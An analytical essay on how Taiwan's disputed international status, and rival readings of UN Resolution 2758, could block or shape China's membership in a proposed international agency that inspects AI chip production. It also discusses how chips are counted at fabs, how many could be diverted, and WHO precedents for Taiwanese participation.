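# Taiwan's status as a constraint on Chinese participation in an international AI agency

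## The argument that Taiwan could keep China out of an AI agency

Several researchers have proposed an international agency to monitor the specialised chips used to train and run advanced AI systems. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips. The People's Republic of China, one of the two leading AI powers, claims Taiwan as part of its territory and objects when intergovernmental bodies treat the authorities there as a government. An agency that wants both China's membership and access to Taiwan's factories may therefore have to choose between them or accept Beijing's terms for having both.

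An international AI agency would run into the dispute over Taiwan's status as soon as an inspector wanted to count the AI chips leaving a fab (a chip factory) in Hsinchu, the city in northern Taiwan where the chipmaker TSMC has its headquarters. The company can agree to a visit, but only a public authority can admit the inspector to the territory, grant legal immunity, compel the company to open its shipping records and punish it if the records are false. In Hsinchu that authority is the government in Taipei. If the agency applied to Taipei, it would be treating Taiwan's authorities as a government, a status Beijing denies them. Applying to Beijing instead would mean seeking permission from a government that has never controlled Taiwan, and implicitly accepting Beijing's claim to the island, which Taipei rejects and Washington does not endorse.

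The choice can have legal effects that nobody at the agency intends. A contributor to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Talking Points* distinguishes recognition, statehood and sovereignty, which people often conflate. Recognition is a unilateral political act with legal consequences, such as immunity in foreign courts. Governments can grant it expressly or by implication, and scholarly work and court cases suggest that concluding a treaty may be enough to imply it. Beijing therefore has a reason to look closely at who signs an inspection agreement, even one intended only to deal with chips.

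### What an AI agency would do

In these proposals, an AI agency is an intergovernmental body that would set rules for advanced AI and check whether its members follow them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tracks declared nuclear material and sends inspectors to verify the declarations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) refers to many such proposals. One of them, a 2025 plan by Robinson, calls for an agency under United Nations auspices that the United States and China would start negotiating immediately and set up in an initial form by 2028.

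*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. It proposes a coalition under an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. A technical body below the council would track chips, safeguard their manufacture and verify their use. The draft relies on chips because they are expensive and specialised and because frontier AI takes thousands of them. It would bar anyone from keeping more computing power outside monitored facilities than that of sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three uncounted servers of eight processors each, in one building, would break that limit, so it matters that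 chips are counted as they leave the factory.

Several papers describe ways to monitor the chip factories themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a hypothetical system, which it expressly does not recommend, in which cutting-edge fabs report their AI chips and chip-making machines while monitors watch the perimeter for anything that leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cameras and interviews with employees. Inspectors would compare a fab's real capacity with the capacity its owner claimed and look for unauthorised production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, ranks visits to data centres, fabs and chip storage sites as the most straightforward and considers them feasible today, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

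Scher and colleagues, who want China on the governing council, concede that Taiwan "complicates our agreement concept" and say that any AI agreement must consider how to address this. They suggest that Taiwan adhere to the agreement without signing it, following the model of its existing nuclear inspections.

### Taiwan's government and the resolution of 1971

When the United Nations was founded in 1945, the government of the Republic of China held China's seat, including its permanent place on the Security Council. That government lost the civil war to the Communists, who proclaimed the People's Republic in Beijing on 1 October 1949, and it withdrew to Taiwan. It has governed the island ever since, first under one-party rule and later as a democracy of some 23 million people. The People's Republic has never administered Taiwan. Despite losing the mainland, the government in Taipei kept the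 UN seat for another 22 years in the name of the whole country.

In 1971 the General Assembly considered which government should hold China's seat. According to the United Nations record of the proceedings, 23 states sponsored a draft that would restore the rights of the People's Republic and expel the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, who led the government in Taipei. To prevent this, the United States and its supporters proposed requiring a two-thirds majority for expulsion and, separately, giving both governments seats. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes in *China’s Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025) that the Assembly rejected the two-thirds requirement, adopted the 23-state draft and never voted on the proposal to seat both governments.

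Thant (1971), in *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General*, reported that the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. In the resolution's one operative paragraph, the Assembly recognised the representatives of the government in Beijing as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled Chiang's representatives from the UN and from "all the organizations related to it". The paragraph does not mention Taiwan, its people or sovereignty over the island.

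Taiwan's status in international law remains disputed. Chen (2023), in *Breaking Through the Challenges of Taiwan’s International Engagement*, finds that scholars disagree over whether it is part of China, an independent state or a unique kind of political entity. In a statement that appears in Global Times' *Lai authorities’ distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026), Beijing supports its claim to Taiwan with the Cairo Declaration of 1943, in which the Allies called for Japan to return Taiwan to China, and the Potsdam Proclamation of 1945, which reaffirmed it. Lin, in *Resolution 2758 and Taiwan’s Global Struggle for Recognition*, an opinion piece sympathetic to Taipei, argues that these wartime statements lacked the force of a treaty. According to Lin, Japan gave up its claim in the San Francisco Peace Treaty of 1951, and the signatories left Taiwan's future open.

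### One principle and many policies

Beijing's one-China principle is different from the one-China policies of other governments. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' position paper lists the principle's three parts: there is one China in the world, Taiwan is an inalienable part of its territory, and the government of the People's Republic is the sole legal government of the whole. Other governments set their own one-China policies. Chen explains that many states recognise Beijing as the only representative of China without accepting its claim to Taiwan.

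Some governments adopt the one-China principle outright. In a joint statement with China in June 2024, Pakistan reaffirmed its commitment to the principle and called Taiwan an inalienable part of the territory of the People's Republic (Taipei Times, 2024). The United States acknowledges the Chinese position without adopting it, and maintains unofficial relations with Taipei. Its policy rests on the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, three joint communiqués with Beijing and the Six Assurances that the Reagan administration gave Taipei in 1982. In 2026, President Donald Trump appeared to depart from this policy after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing, but an American diplomat confirmed it in June (Sim, 2026). The two presidents met again at the White House in September, and the next day Washington's envoy to China said that the policy had not changed (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

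A government with an American-style one-China policy can recognise Beijing and still want an AI agency's inspectors to deal with Taipei. But a government that has endorsed the one-China principle would have trouble explaining a vote for that arrangement.

### The rival readings of Resolution 2758

Beijing holds that the resolution settled "once and for all" who represents the whole of China, including Taiwan, in the UN. It argues in the position paper that in 1949 a new government replaced an old one within the same state, so China's sovereignty and borders did not change and the new government inherited the right to speak for the whole country. It also argues that the UN accepts representatives only from sovereign states, so Taiwan, as part of China, cannot send any.

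In response to the objection that the text never mentions Taiwan, the ministry argues that the "Republic of China" that signed the UN Charter in 1945 was the government of China, whereas the body that used the same name in Taipei after 1949 had no authority to act for the country. By this account, the drafters in 1971 could not refer to expelling the representatives of the Republic of China, because that would have conceded the title to Taipei, or to expelling "the Taiwan authorities", so they named Chiang instead. Beijing also treats the failure of the proposal for two seats as proof that the Assembly had ruled out "two Chinas" and "one China, one Taiwan".

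Beijing also relies on practice since the vote. The foreign ministry cites opinions of the UN's Office of Legal Affairs that the UN considers Taiwan a province of China "with no separate status", and says that 183 countries have established relations with Beijing on the basis of the one-China principle. *联大第2758号决议权威不容撼动* (2026), published in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily for the 55th anniversary of the vote, argues that states that have followed the principle for decades cannot legally reverse their position. It also dismisses as absurd the call for Taiwan's "meaningful participation" in international organisations, a phrase that Taiwan's supporters chose because it stops short of membership. In September 2026 the ministry's spokesperson Mao Ning repeated that China has a single seat in the UN, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan has never been a country and will never be one* (2026).

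Taipei reads the same paragraph as deciding only who holds China's seat at the UN. *Taiwan's rebuttal to UNGA Resolution 2758* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Taiwan, 2022) argues that the Assembly neither declared Taiwan part of the People's Republic nor authorised Beijing to represent Taiwan, and that the two sides are not subordinate to each other. On this view, only the government that Taiwan's voters elect can represent them abroad. Vice Foreign Minister Ger Baushuan repeated this argument on 1 September 2026, at the start of Taipei's yearly campaign for admission to the UN (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

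Chen makes the legal argument for this reading. In 1971 member states voted on which of two governments should speak for China. The Assembly can decide that, but it cannot settle whether Taiwan is a state or who owns it, and opinions from the UN's legal staff cannot enlarge what the members decided. Chen also describes a 2007 episode that bears directly on any future AI treaty. A diplomatic ally of Taiwan tried to deposit Taiwan's ratification of the convention against discrimination against women with the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon. Ban rejected it, saying that under Resolution 2758 the UN considers Taiwan "for all purposes to be an integral part" of the People's Republic. The United States and other democracies objected, and Ban then confirmed that the UN would stop saying that Taiwan is a part of China. The German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC’s Distortion of UN General Assembly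 Resolution 2758*, a report that Taiwan's foreign ministry helped to fund, likewise argues that Beijing ignores the limits on the UN's power to make international law.

The US government agrees with Taiwan about what Resolution 2758 leaves out, but does not endorse Taiwan's claim to sovereignty. The Taiwan International Solidarity Act, a bill whose wording appears in Global Taiwan Institute's *Resolution 2758 and the Fallacy of Beijing's UN One China Principle* (2021), would write this view into US law. Under the bill, the resolution did not address who represents Taiwan's people in the UN or related bodies, took no position on relations between China and Taiwan, and did not mention Taiwan's sovereignty. The House of Representatives passed the bill unanimously in May 2025, Taiwan News reported, and a Senate committee sent a companion bill to the full Senate that October.

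Several other legislatures have taken the same position. Lin cites a 2024 motion of the Australian Senate, a 2025 motion of the Czech Senate and similar positions in the Dutch and European parliaments. 張 (2026), in *2758號決議隻字未提台灣! 外交部籲聯合國勿配合中國消滅中華民國*, relays a statement by Taiwan's foreign ministry that adds the executives or legislatures of Japan, Britain, Sweden, Canada and Belgium. These statements carry unequal weight, since a parliamentary motion does not commit the government that would negotiate an AI treaty. *The mischaracterisation of democratic Taiwan* (2026), a declaration by members of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, commits only the members who signed it.

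### The argument in four premises

Against this background the argument that Taiwan could keep China out of an AI agency runs as follows.

1. An effective AI agency must verify chip production in Taiwan.
2. Verification there requires a legal relation between the agency and whoever controls access to the fabs.
3. Beijing treats any official relation of that kind as a breach of the one-China principle.
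4. Beijing would put that breach above what it gains from the agency.

It follows that China stays out, or joins only on terms that shape the agency.

The first premise concerns industry and engineering. Lin puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at nearly 90 per cent, but the premise also requires that inspectors could not learn what they need elsewhere, for instance by counting chips as they arrive at data centres.

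The second premise depends heavily on what counts as a "legal relation". The most obvious kind is a treaty, but inspectors might also get a right of entry through a contract with the company, an exchange of letters with an office that is not formally a ministry, or a condition that a supplier attaches to its machines. Each of these would involve Taipei to a different degree.

The third premise concerns Beijing's conduct and depends on the word "official". Beijing's public doctrine is strict and backed by domestic law. According to ISDP (2025), a paper on the rival interpretations, Beijing has made it a crime to advocate Taiwan's participation in international organisations that require statehood. But the doctrine does not settle what Beijing does when Taiwan takes part in a body under another description, or when inspectors enter Taiwan without anyone signing as a government.

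The fourth premise is a comparison, so whether it holds depends on what the agency offers China. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China would hold one of two seats on the council, with a veto over the technical body and a way to check American data centres. China would find it easier to refuse an agency that gave it an ordinary vote among many and little insight into American work.

### Blocking an agency and shaping it

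Taiwan's status blocks an agency if Beijing refuses to join because of it, or if the negotiations collapse over it. The other members could still go ahead without China, but their agency would have no right to inspect anything there. China's absence would count as blocking only if Taiwan was the reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an agency of American allies without China more likely anyway, citing general antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American export controls on chips, and Western fears of espionage, but not Taiwan.

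Taiwan's status shapes an agency if China joins after the founders have changed the design to make that possible. The changes could be small, such as a label for Taiwan on documents or a rule about who signs, or they could be substantive. The founders might leave Taiwan's fabs outside the inspection system, or let inspectors in only with Beijing's consent. The World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization have at times required such consent for Taiwanese participants at their meetings. Taipei limits these bargains because it controls access to the fabs and can refuse any formula that presents its officials as Beijing's subordinates.

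China could continue to shape the agency after the treaty enters into force. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member can request a challenge inspection at a suspect site, but the council must approve it, and the council takes all proactive decisions by consensus. China could therefore accept a vague clause on Taiwan at the founding and later withhold its consent whenever inspectors wanted to use it. The agency would then include China but have a lasting gap in its count of chips.

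If the agency does not need access to Taiwan's fabs, the question of permission does not arise. If it does need access and Beijing tolerates some forms of contact with Taiwan, negotiators can look for one of those, which would shape the agency but let China join. Taiwan would keep China out only if Beijing rejected every workable form of access and cared more about that than about everything else the agency would give it.

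## Whether an agency would need access to Taiwan's foundries

The first premise, that an effective AI agency must verify chip production in Taiwan, rests partly on how much the island produces. Industry figures support the claim about output, although most measure something slightly different from what an agency would need to know. Whether inspectors could count the chips elsewhere instead depends mainly on how small a hidden stock the agency has to find.

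### Taiwan's share of production

A finished AI chip, or accelerator, is a package of several parts. One or more logic dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply them with data. Companies such as Nvidia design accelerators and pay foundries to make the logic dies. A figure for "Taiwan's share" may therefore refer to all leading-edge logic, only the logic in accelerators, or the packaging that joins logic and memory.

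Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic for AI chips at around 90 per cent in late 2025. That figure includes production at TSMC's factories outside Taiwan. Lin's figure of nearly 90 per cent is Taiwan's share of all the most advanced chips, including those in phones. The two figures were almost interchangeable while TSMC made all its leading-edge chips in Taiwan. Since late 2024 it has also made some in the United States, so its market share now overstates Taiwan's.

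Scher and colleagues say that Taiwan produces most of the world's accelerators. They add that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. Inspectors with access to those plants could observe a large part of the world's AI chip production.

*TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC and other companies are turning sugarcane fields around the city of Taibao into one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases. Taiwan's packaging capacity is therefore still growing, but the paper does not give the island's share of the world total.

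### Production outside Taiwan

The main alternative is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the first fab there has made chips in volume since late 2024 on N4, a four-nanometre-class process. N4 is a refinement of the five-nanometre process, so Phoenix can already make the kind of logic dies most accelerators use. The fab also supplies Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026 for phones, tablets and watches.

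TSMC's second Arizona fab will use a three-nanometre process. The company moved the start of volume production there from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers urged it to go faster (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). The new date leaves little slack, because Chen expected TSMC to start moving in equipment in the last quarter of 2026 (*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026), and a plant can then take up to a year to qualify its production lines (TrendForce, *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, 2025).

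The longer-term plan is much larger, with twelve fabs and packaging plants at a total cost of $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC says six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre are already under way. But TSMC's newest processes will reach Phoenix late. The third fab should make two-nanometre chips by the end of the decade, GeekRadar reports, and the fifth, where construction began on 4 December 2026, has no public production date.

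Packaging lags further behind. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Until that plant or another American one can do the work, accelerator dies made in Phoenix have to go abroad, possibly to Taiwan, to be packaged into usable chips.

TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, matters less for this purpose, because it makes older types of chip, mainly for cars and image sensors.

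Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart 2026), a short article on a news site, puts the best stable process at SMIC, China's largest foundry, one to two generations behind TSMC. It also notes that American export controls have stopped TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies. Chinese developers therefore depend increasingly on fabs in mainland China, while American developers depend on Taiwan. An agency that counted chips only in mainland China would miss the main source of American computing power, so Beijing has its own reason to want a count in Taiwan.

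### From blank wafer to accelerator

A fab starts with a blank silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. Machines coat it, project a pattern onto it through a mask and etch the pattern into the surface. They repeat this cycle for each layer, and completing all the layers takes roughly three months for an advanced chip. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical dies. Testers find the ones that work, a saw separates them, and a packaging plant mounts them beside stacks of memory.

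| Stage | What an inspector could count | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Blank wafers entering the line, usually in carriers of 25 | The fab: mostly in Taiwan, some in Arizona; mainland China for many Chinese designs |
| Patterning and etching | Wafers in progress, machine hours, mask sets in use | The same fab |
| Finished wafer | Wafers leaving the line and the dies on each | The same fab |
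| Wafer test and cutting | Working dies and rejects | The foundry or a specialist testing firm |
| Packaging | Logic dies and memory stacks going in, packages coming out | Largely Taiwan; TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant is under construction |
| Final test and server assembly | Accelerators with serial numbers, completed servers | Taiwan and assembly plants in several other countries |

Chips become easier to recognise, and easier to move, as they advance through production. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors can identify a current AI chip by its large memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but they also concede that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function. The first remark fits a finished accelerator, which has its memory attached. The second fits earlier stages, when a logic die has no memory attached and a wafer of accelerator dies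 can travel through the same machines as a wafer of phone processors. To tell the wafers apart inside the fab, an inspector would have to know which mask set belongs to which product, and that information is a trade secret of the foundry's customers.

An inspector at the start of the production line can count wafers reliably without knowing what they will become. An inspector at the end knows exactly what each chip is but sees only the chips that arrive there. A complete account needs both counts and a way to reconcile them.

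### What the verification proposals require

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes this sort of reconciliation. Companies along the supply chain would register their production sites and keep a chain of custody, a document trail for every transfer and every period in storage. Inspectors would audit inventories at the fabs and compare them with the records. If an agreement required security features inside the chips, experts would also examine the designs and test randomly chosen samples to make sure that nobody had built in a way around them.

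The report considers fab inspection manageable because fewer than twenty facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, and rates it as highly feasible within a year. But that rating refers to technical obstacles and assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The passages on fabs cite TSMC's list of factories but do not discuss who would admit inspectors to Taiwan. The report notes that monitoring becomes easier when fewer governments have to take part, but Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard to include in such a count.

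The chip production article in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further by having the technical body track every new AI chip from fabrication until it is installed in a declared facility. Monitoring would cover logic dies, memory, testing, packaging and assembly. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production to prevent members from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

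That article never mentions Taiwan, although its commentary names TSMC as the dominant manufacturer. Taiwan appears only in the notes to the article on the treaty's institutions, where the drafters suggest that it adhere without signing. The separation matters because, by default, the production article says AI chip production must stop wherever tracking is not feasible or not in place. If the dispute over Taiwan's status kept inspectors out of TSMC's fabs, the treaty would require a halt to most of the world's AI chip production. Only Taipei could enforce a halt on the island, and it would not be a signatory.

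Another article allows supervised manufacture of AI chips only by parties. The drafters would have to write an exception for Taiwan or define "party" broadly enough to include an adherent that has not signed. Neither change would be hard to draft, but both would raise the question of Taiwan's status in the main text of the treaty, where Beijing would have to accept the wording.

### How many chips a small error could hide

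A simple calculation shows how accurate the count at a fab would have to be. Suppose that a foundry in Taiwan starts 10,000 wafers a month for one accelerator, and that each die measures 814 square millimetres, the size of the die in Nvidia's H100. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer of diameter *d*, with die area *S*, is

πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S).

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies. The foundry therefore makes 630,000 candidate dies a month. If 70 per cent of them work (a proportion called the yield), that leaves 441,000.

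An undeclared share of 1 per cent would be about 4,400 dies a month, or some 53,000 a year. That many H100s would cost roughly $140 million a month at 2025 prices, which a determined government could afford. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the amount of training their treaty prohibits. At the same efficiency, 4,400 H100s would need less than three days.

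Someone could divert these dies in two ways. The simpler is to run an extra 100 undeclared wafers through the fab. They would fill four standard carriers, which would fit in the boot of a car. Monitoring of missile factories under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the drafters cite as a precedent, relied on checking vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but a search for wafers would have to cover almost anything that leaves the site. An inspector who counts wafers at the start and end of the line would still notice the extra hundred, whatever the yield.

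The other way is to declare all the wafers but understate how many of their dies work. A company could account for all of the missing dies by reporting a yield of 69.3 per cent when the true figure was 70. This would be hard for an inspector to detect, mainly because nobody outside the company knows the true yield, and it changes as engineers adjust the process. Chance is a smaller problem. If dies failed independently of one another, random variation would typically move the monthly total by only about 360.

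In the simplest model of chip defects, the yield equals e^(−AD), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. A yield of 70 per cent on a die this large implies about 0.044 fatal defects per square centimetre. An ordinary change in the condition of a machine could raise that number by less than 3 per cent, which would be enough to lower the yield to 69.3 per cent.

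Public information is too coarse to settle this question. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* describes yields in Arizona as "comparable" to those in Taiwan, but in this example a difference of one percentage point amounts to 6,300 dies a month, more than the entire diversion.

Inspectors could avoid estimating the yield if they counted the rejects. Every candidate die is either good or bad, so the 441,000 good dies and 189,000 rejects must add up to 630,000. Scher and colleagues propose treating broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction, and the agency could apply the same rule to rejected dies. It would also have to retest a sample, because a dishonest company could label working dies as rejects and retrieve them later. All of this requires access to the test site. Some of the work could move abroad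 if foundries shipped whole wafers to another country for testing, but inspectors there would not see any wafers kept back in Taiwan.

Moving production to Arizona would only slowly reduce the need for access to Taiwan. If nine-tenths of the production in this example moved to Phoenix, the remaining 1,000 wafers a month in Taiwan would still yield 44,100 good dies. An agency that wanted a complete count would have to keep visiting Taiwan until its fabs stopped making accelerators, and would need some way to confirm that they had stopped.

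### Counting somewhere else

Critics can argue that an agency might not need access to Taiwan's foundries because the supply chain has other chokepoints, many of them in countries whose governments can sign a treaty without dispute. An agency could use several of these together, and each would make cheating harder.

The chip supply chain is narrowest at lithography, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Inspectors could track each machine from the Netherlands to its buyer and estimate how many AI chips a fab could make with it. The estimate would only be an upper limit, because the machines also print phone chips. A foundry could shift a little production from phone processors to accelerators without buying new equipment. The method would also miss Chinese fabs that make AI chips with older lithography machines, and it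 could not establish what the machines already in Taiwan are used to make.

Counting memory would measure production closer to the finished product. Scher and colleagues note that two or three companies dominate HBM production, much of which takes place in South Korea. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes, so the 4,400 diverted dies would need about 350,000 gigabytes a month. If memory shipments exceeded what the declared accelerators could use, inspectors would know something was wrong. This is probably the best cross-check outside the foundry, but a state could defeat it with an old stockpile, memory from an undeclared supplier, or a design without HBM. Some specialised AI chips already keep their data in memory on the logic die. The American manufacturer Micron makes part of its memory in Taiwan, so a full count would still take inspectors there.

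Chip designers' order books would be easier to obtain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and American authorities could require it to report how many dies it ordered, received and sold. That might be enough for an American regulator, but China would be joining the agency largely to check on the United States and its companies, and would have little reason to trust a count that those companies supplied and the US government certified.

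By the time servers are assembled, inspectors can read the chips' serial numbers and record the buyer. But assembly takes place at more sites than chipmaking, and a state that had diverted several thousand dies could package and assemble them at an undeclared site. Inspectors at the declared plants would find nothing missing, because their records would begin with the chips that arrived there.

Customs records have a similar weakness, since they show what shippers declare and a small box of dies is easy to misdescribe. The same die may also appear several times as it crosses borders for packaging and assembly, while a chip that stays in Taiwan never appears. The most useful records cover exports from the island and come from a customs service that answers to Taipei. An agency that relied on them would avoid an inspection visit but would still need an understanding with the authorities there.

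A more ambitious substitute is to have the chips report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one version, in which a chip answers signals from servers in known places and the delay sets a maximum distance between them. Each chip needs a secret digital key that its owner cannot extract and copy to another device. The paper estimates that building this into new AI chips securely enough would take at least two years. A separate secure processor, attached to each chip in a sealed enclosure, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors could install these processors at data centres rather than in Taiwan. But a diverted chip would never receive one, so the agency would still need to know how many chips existed.

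### Counting in data centres

Inspecting data centres is the most serious alternative to inspecting foundries, because an agency would have to visit data centres in any case. Millions of AI chips have already left the factories, and inspectors cannot find them by checking new production. Data centres are also where the chips run, so inspectors would go there to check what they are used for. If inspectors could find every relevant data centre, they would not need to know how many chips TSMC had made.

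Scher and colleagues think sites with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. They think intelligence services could probably also find sites with around 10,000. It is unclear whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to detect.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is less confident about the middle of that range. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centres worldwide already have capacities above ten megawatts. The report considers it feasible for a state that can get the chips to hide such a site. It also expects developers to get better at training a single model across many locations, in which case twenty sites of 5,000 chips could do the work of one site with 100,000.

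In the foundry example, diverting 1 per cent of output would fill one of these 5,000-chip sites about every five weeks, and all twenty in just under two years. Intelligence services might find some of the sites and an employee might report others, but without a count from the fab, nobody would know how many to look for.

Whether the agency needs the fabs therefore depends on the threshold it enforces. If its rules applied only to sites with 100,000 chips, and training across several sites remained inefficient, it could manage with satellite images, electricity records and visits to data centres. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at sixteen H100s, far too few for a satellite to detect, so their agency would need the fabs.

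An agency would face pressure to lower its thresholds as algorithms improve. The report on verification mechanisms cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. An agency that could do without access to Taiwan's fabs at its founding might therefore need it a few years later, and would have to reopen the question with China already a member.

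An agency limited to data centres would still face part of the Taiwan question, because Taiwan has data centres too. The draft treaty requires each party to register the large clusters within its jurisdiction. If China listed those in Taiwan, it would be claiming authority over sites that it cannot inspect, and Taipei would object. If nobody listed them, a state that wanted to hide chips could keep them in Taiwan. The founders could tolerate that gap more easily than an uncounted fab, because it would leave out only the computing power in Taiwan, not the chips supplied to the rest of the world.

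Model testing comes closest to avoiding the problem. A testing agency would examine finished AI systems for dangerous abilities, mostly at companies in the United States and China, and would not need to keep track of chips. Its main technical difficulties would be confirming that a developer has submitted the same model it uses and running the tests without exposing the model's code. Solving these would require nothing from a foundry. Only developers based in Taiwan would raise the question of status, and the agency could begin without them. The first premise is therefore false for such an agency, and Taiwan gives China little reason to stay out. But the tests cover only the models that developers submit, so the agency could not detect a system that a government had trained in secret.

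## Membership: how one-China terms have kept Taiwan out

Counting chips at the fabs would bring an AI agency into regular contact with Taiwan's authorities. The third premise, that Beijing treats any such official contact as a breach of the one-China principle, does not fully match its conduct at two UN agencies, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Beijing has always opposed Taiwanese membership, but for several years it let Taiwanese officials attend as observers or guests, until it decided that Taipei no longer met its terms.

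### Grades of participation

Beijing's tolerance of Taiwan's participation depends partly on the rights that come with a seat. In WHO, full members have stronger rights than other participants. They send delegations to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting that sets policy, appoints the director-general and approves the budget, according to WHO's *World Health Assembly*.

| Form of participation | What it allows | Taiwan's experience |
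|---|---|---|
| Full member | Speaking, proposing items, voting and standing for governing bodies | Lost its seats in ICAO in 1971 and WHO in 1972 |
| Observer | Attending open meetings, receiving non-confidential papers and speaking with the chair's consent | World Health Assembly, 2009 to 2016 |
| Guest | Attending one particular session; anything more is up to the host | ICAO assembly, 2013 |
| Individual expert | Giving technical advice in a personal capacity, without speaking for a government | Some WHO technical meetings |

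Only members take on duties under the organisation's treaty, so an observer can listen to a debate about reporting rules without having to report anything. An AI agency would need Taiwan to open its fabs and records, which observer status alone would not oblige it to do.

WHO's constitution opens membership to states, and the World Health Assembly can admit a state from outside the UN by simple majority. The Assembly can also grant associate membership to territories that do not run their own foreign relations, but the government responsible for those relations has to apply for them. Under this route, Beijing would have to apply on Taiwan's behalf, and Taipei could not accept without conceding that Beijing speaks for it.

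The constitution does not mention observers, who attend by custom. Shortly before Taiwan's first invitation, an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2009) compared the precedents. The Holy See observes as a non-member state, and treating Taiwan the same way would have implied dual recognition, which both Beijing and Taipei rejected. The Palestinian territories were a more promising model because their status left the question of statehood open, but they had needed a special invitation from the assembly.

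### The World Health Organization

Taipei began asking for observer status at WHO in 1997 and failed every year for more than a decade. In 2004 the World Health Assembly voted 133 to 25 against putting the request on its agenda. Taipei applied for full membership in 2007 and lost by 148 votes to 17.

The SARS epidemic of 2003 had shown that WHO's staff still needed a way to work with Taiwan on outbreaks. In May 2005 the secretariat signed a memorandum of understanding with China's government about technical contacts with the island. Neither side published it, but leaked instructions to staff describe how it worked. Staff who wanted to invite a Taiwanese expert had to send the request through Beijing several weeks ahead and use the name "Taiwan, China".

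Taiwan's prospects for a seat at the World Health Assembly improved when Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang (KMT) became president in May 2008. Ma accepted the "1992 Consensus", the name the KMT and Beijing give to an understanding from talks in 1992. Both say there is one China, and the KMT adds that each side may interpret this in its own way. In January 2009 WHO agreed to deal directly with a contact point in Taipei under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting outbreaks. That April its director-general, Margaret Chan, invited the "Department of Health, Chinese Taipei" to attend the assembly as an observer. She did so with Beijing's agreement and without a vote by the members. The invitation covered only that year's meeting, so Taipei needed a new one every spring.

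Brookings' *Taiwan in the World Health Assembly* describes concessions by both governments. Beijing relaxed its position that Taiwan could not take part separately in a UN agency for states, and accepted a name that sounded more like a state's than "Taiwan, China". Ma settled for less than membership and tolerated the label "Chinese Taipei". Two years later, FPRI's *Taiwan Sovereignty and Participation in International Organizations* (2011) called the result a "modest but still tenuous" breakthrough that Taiwan had not repeated elsewhere.

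WHO's staff used a different name in their own files. An internal memorandum of September 2010 required staff to call the island "Taiwan, Province of China" and to list its data under China, never separately as if it were a state. A Taiwanese legislator published the memorandum in May 2011, and Ma's government protested to WHO. Using two names had allowed Taiwan's minister to sit in the hall while the secretariat's records followed Beijing's position, but this worked only as long as nobody in Taiwan saw the records.

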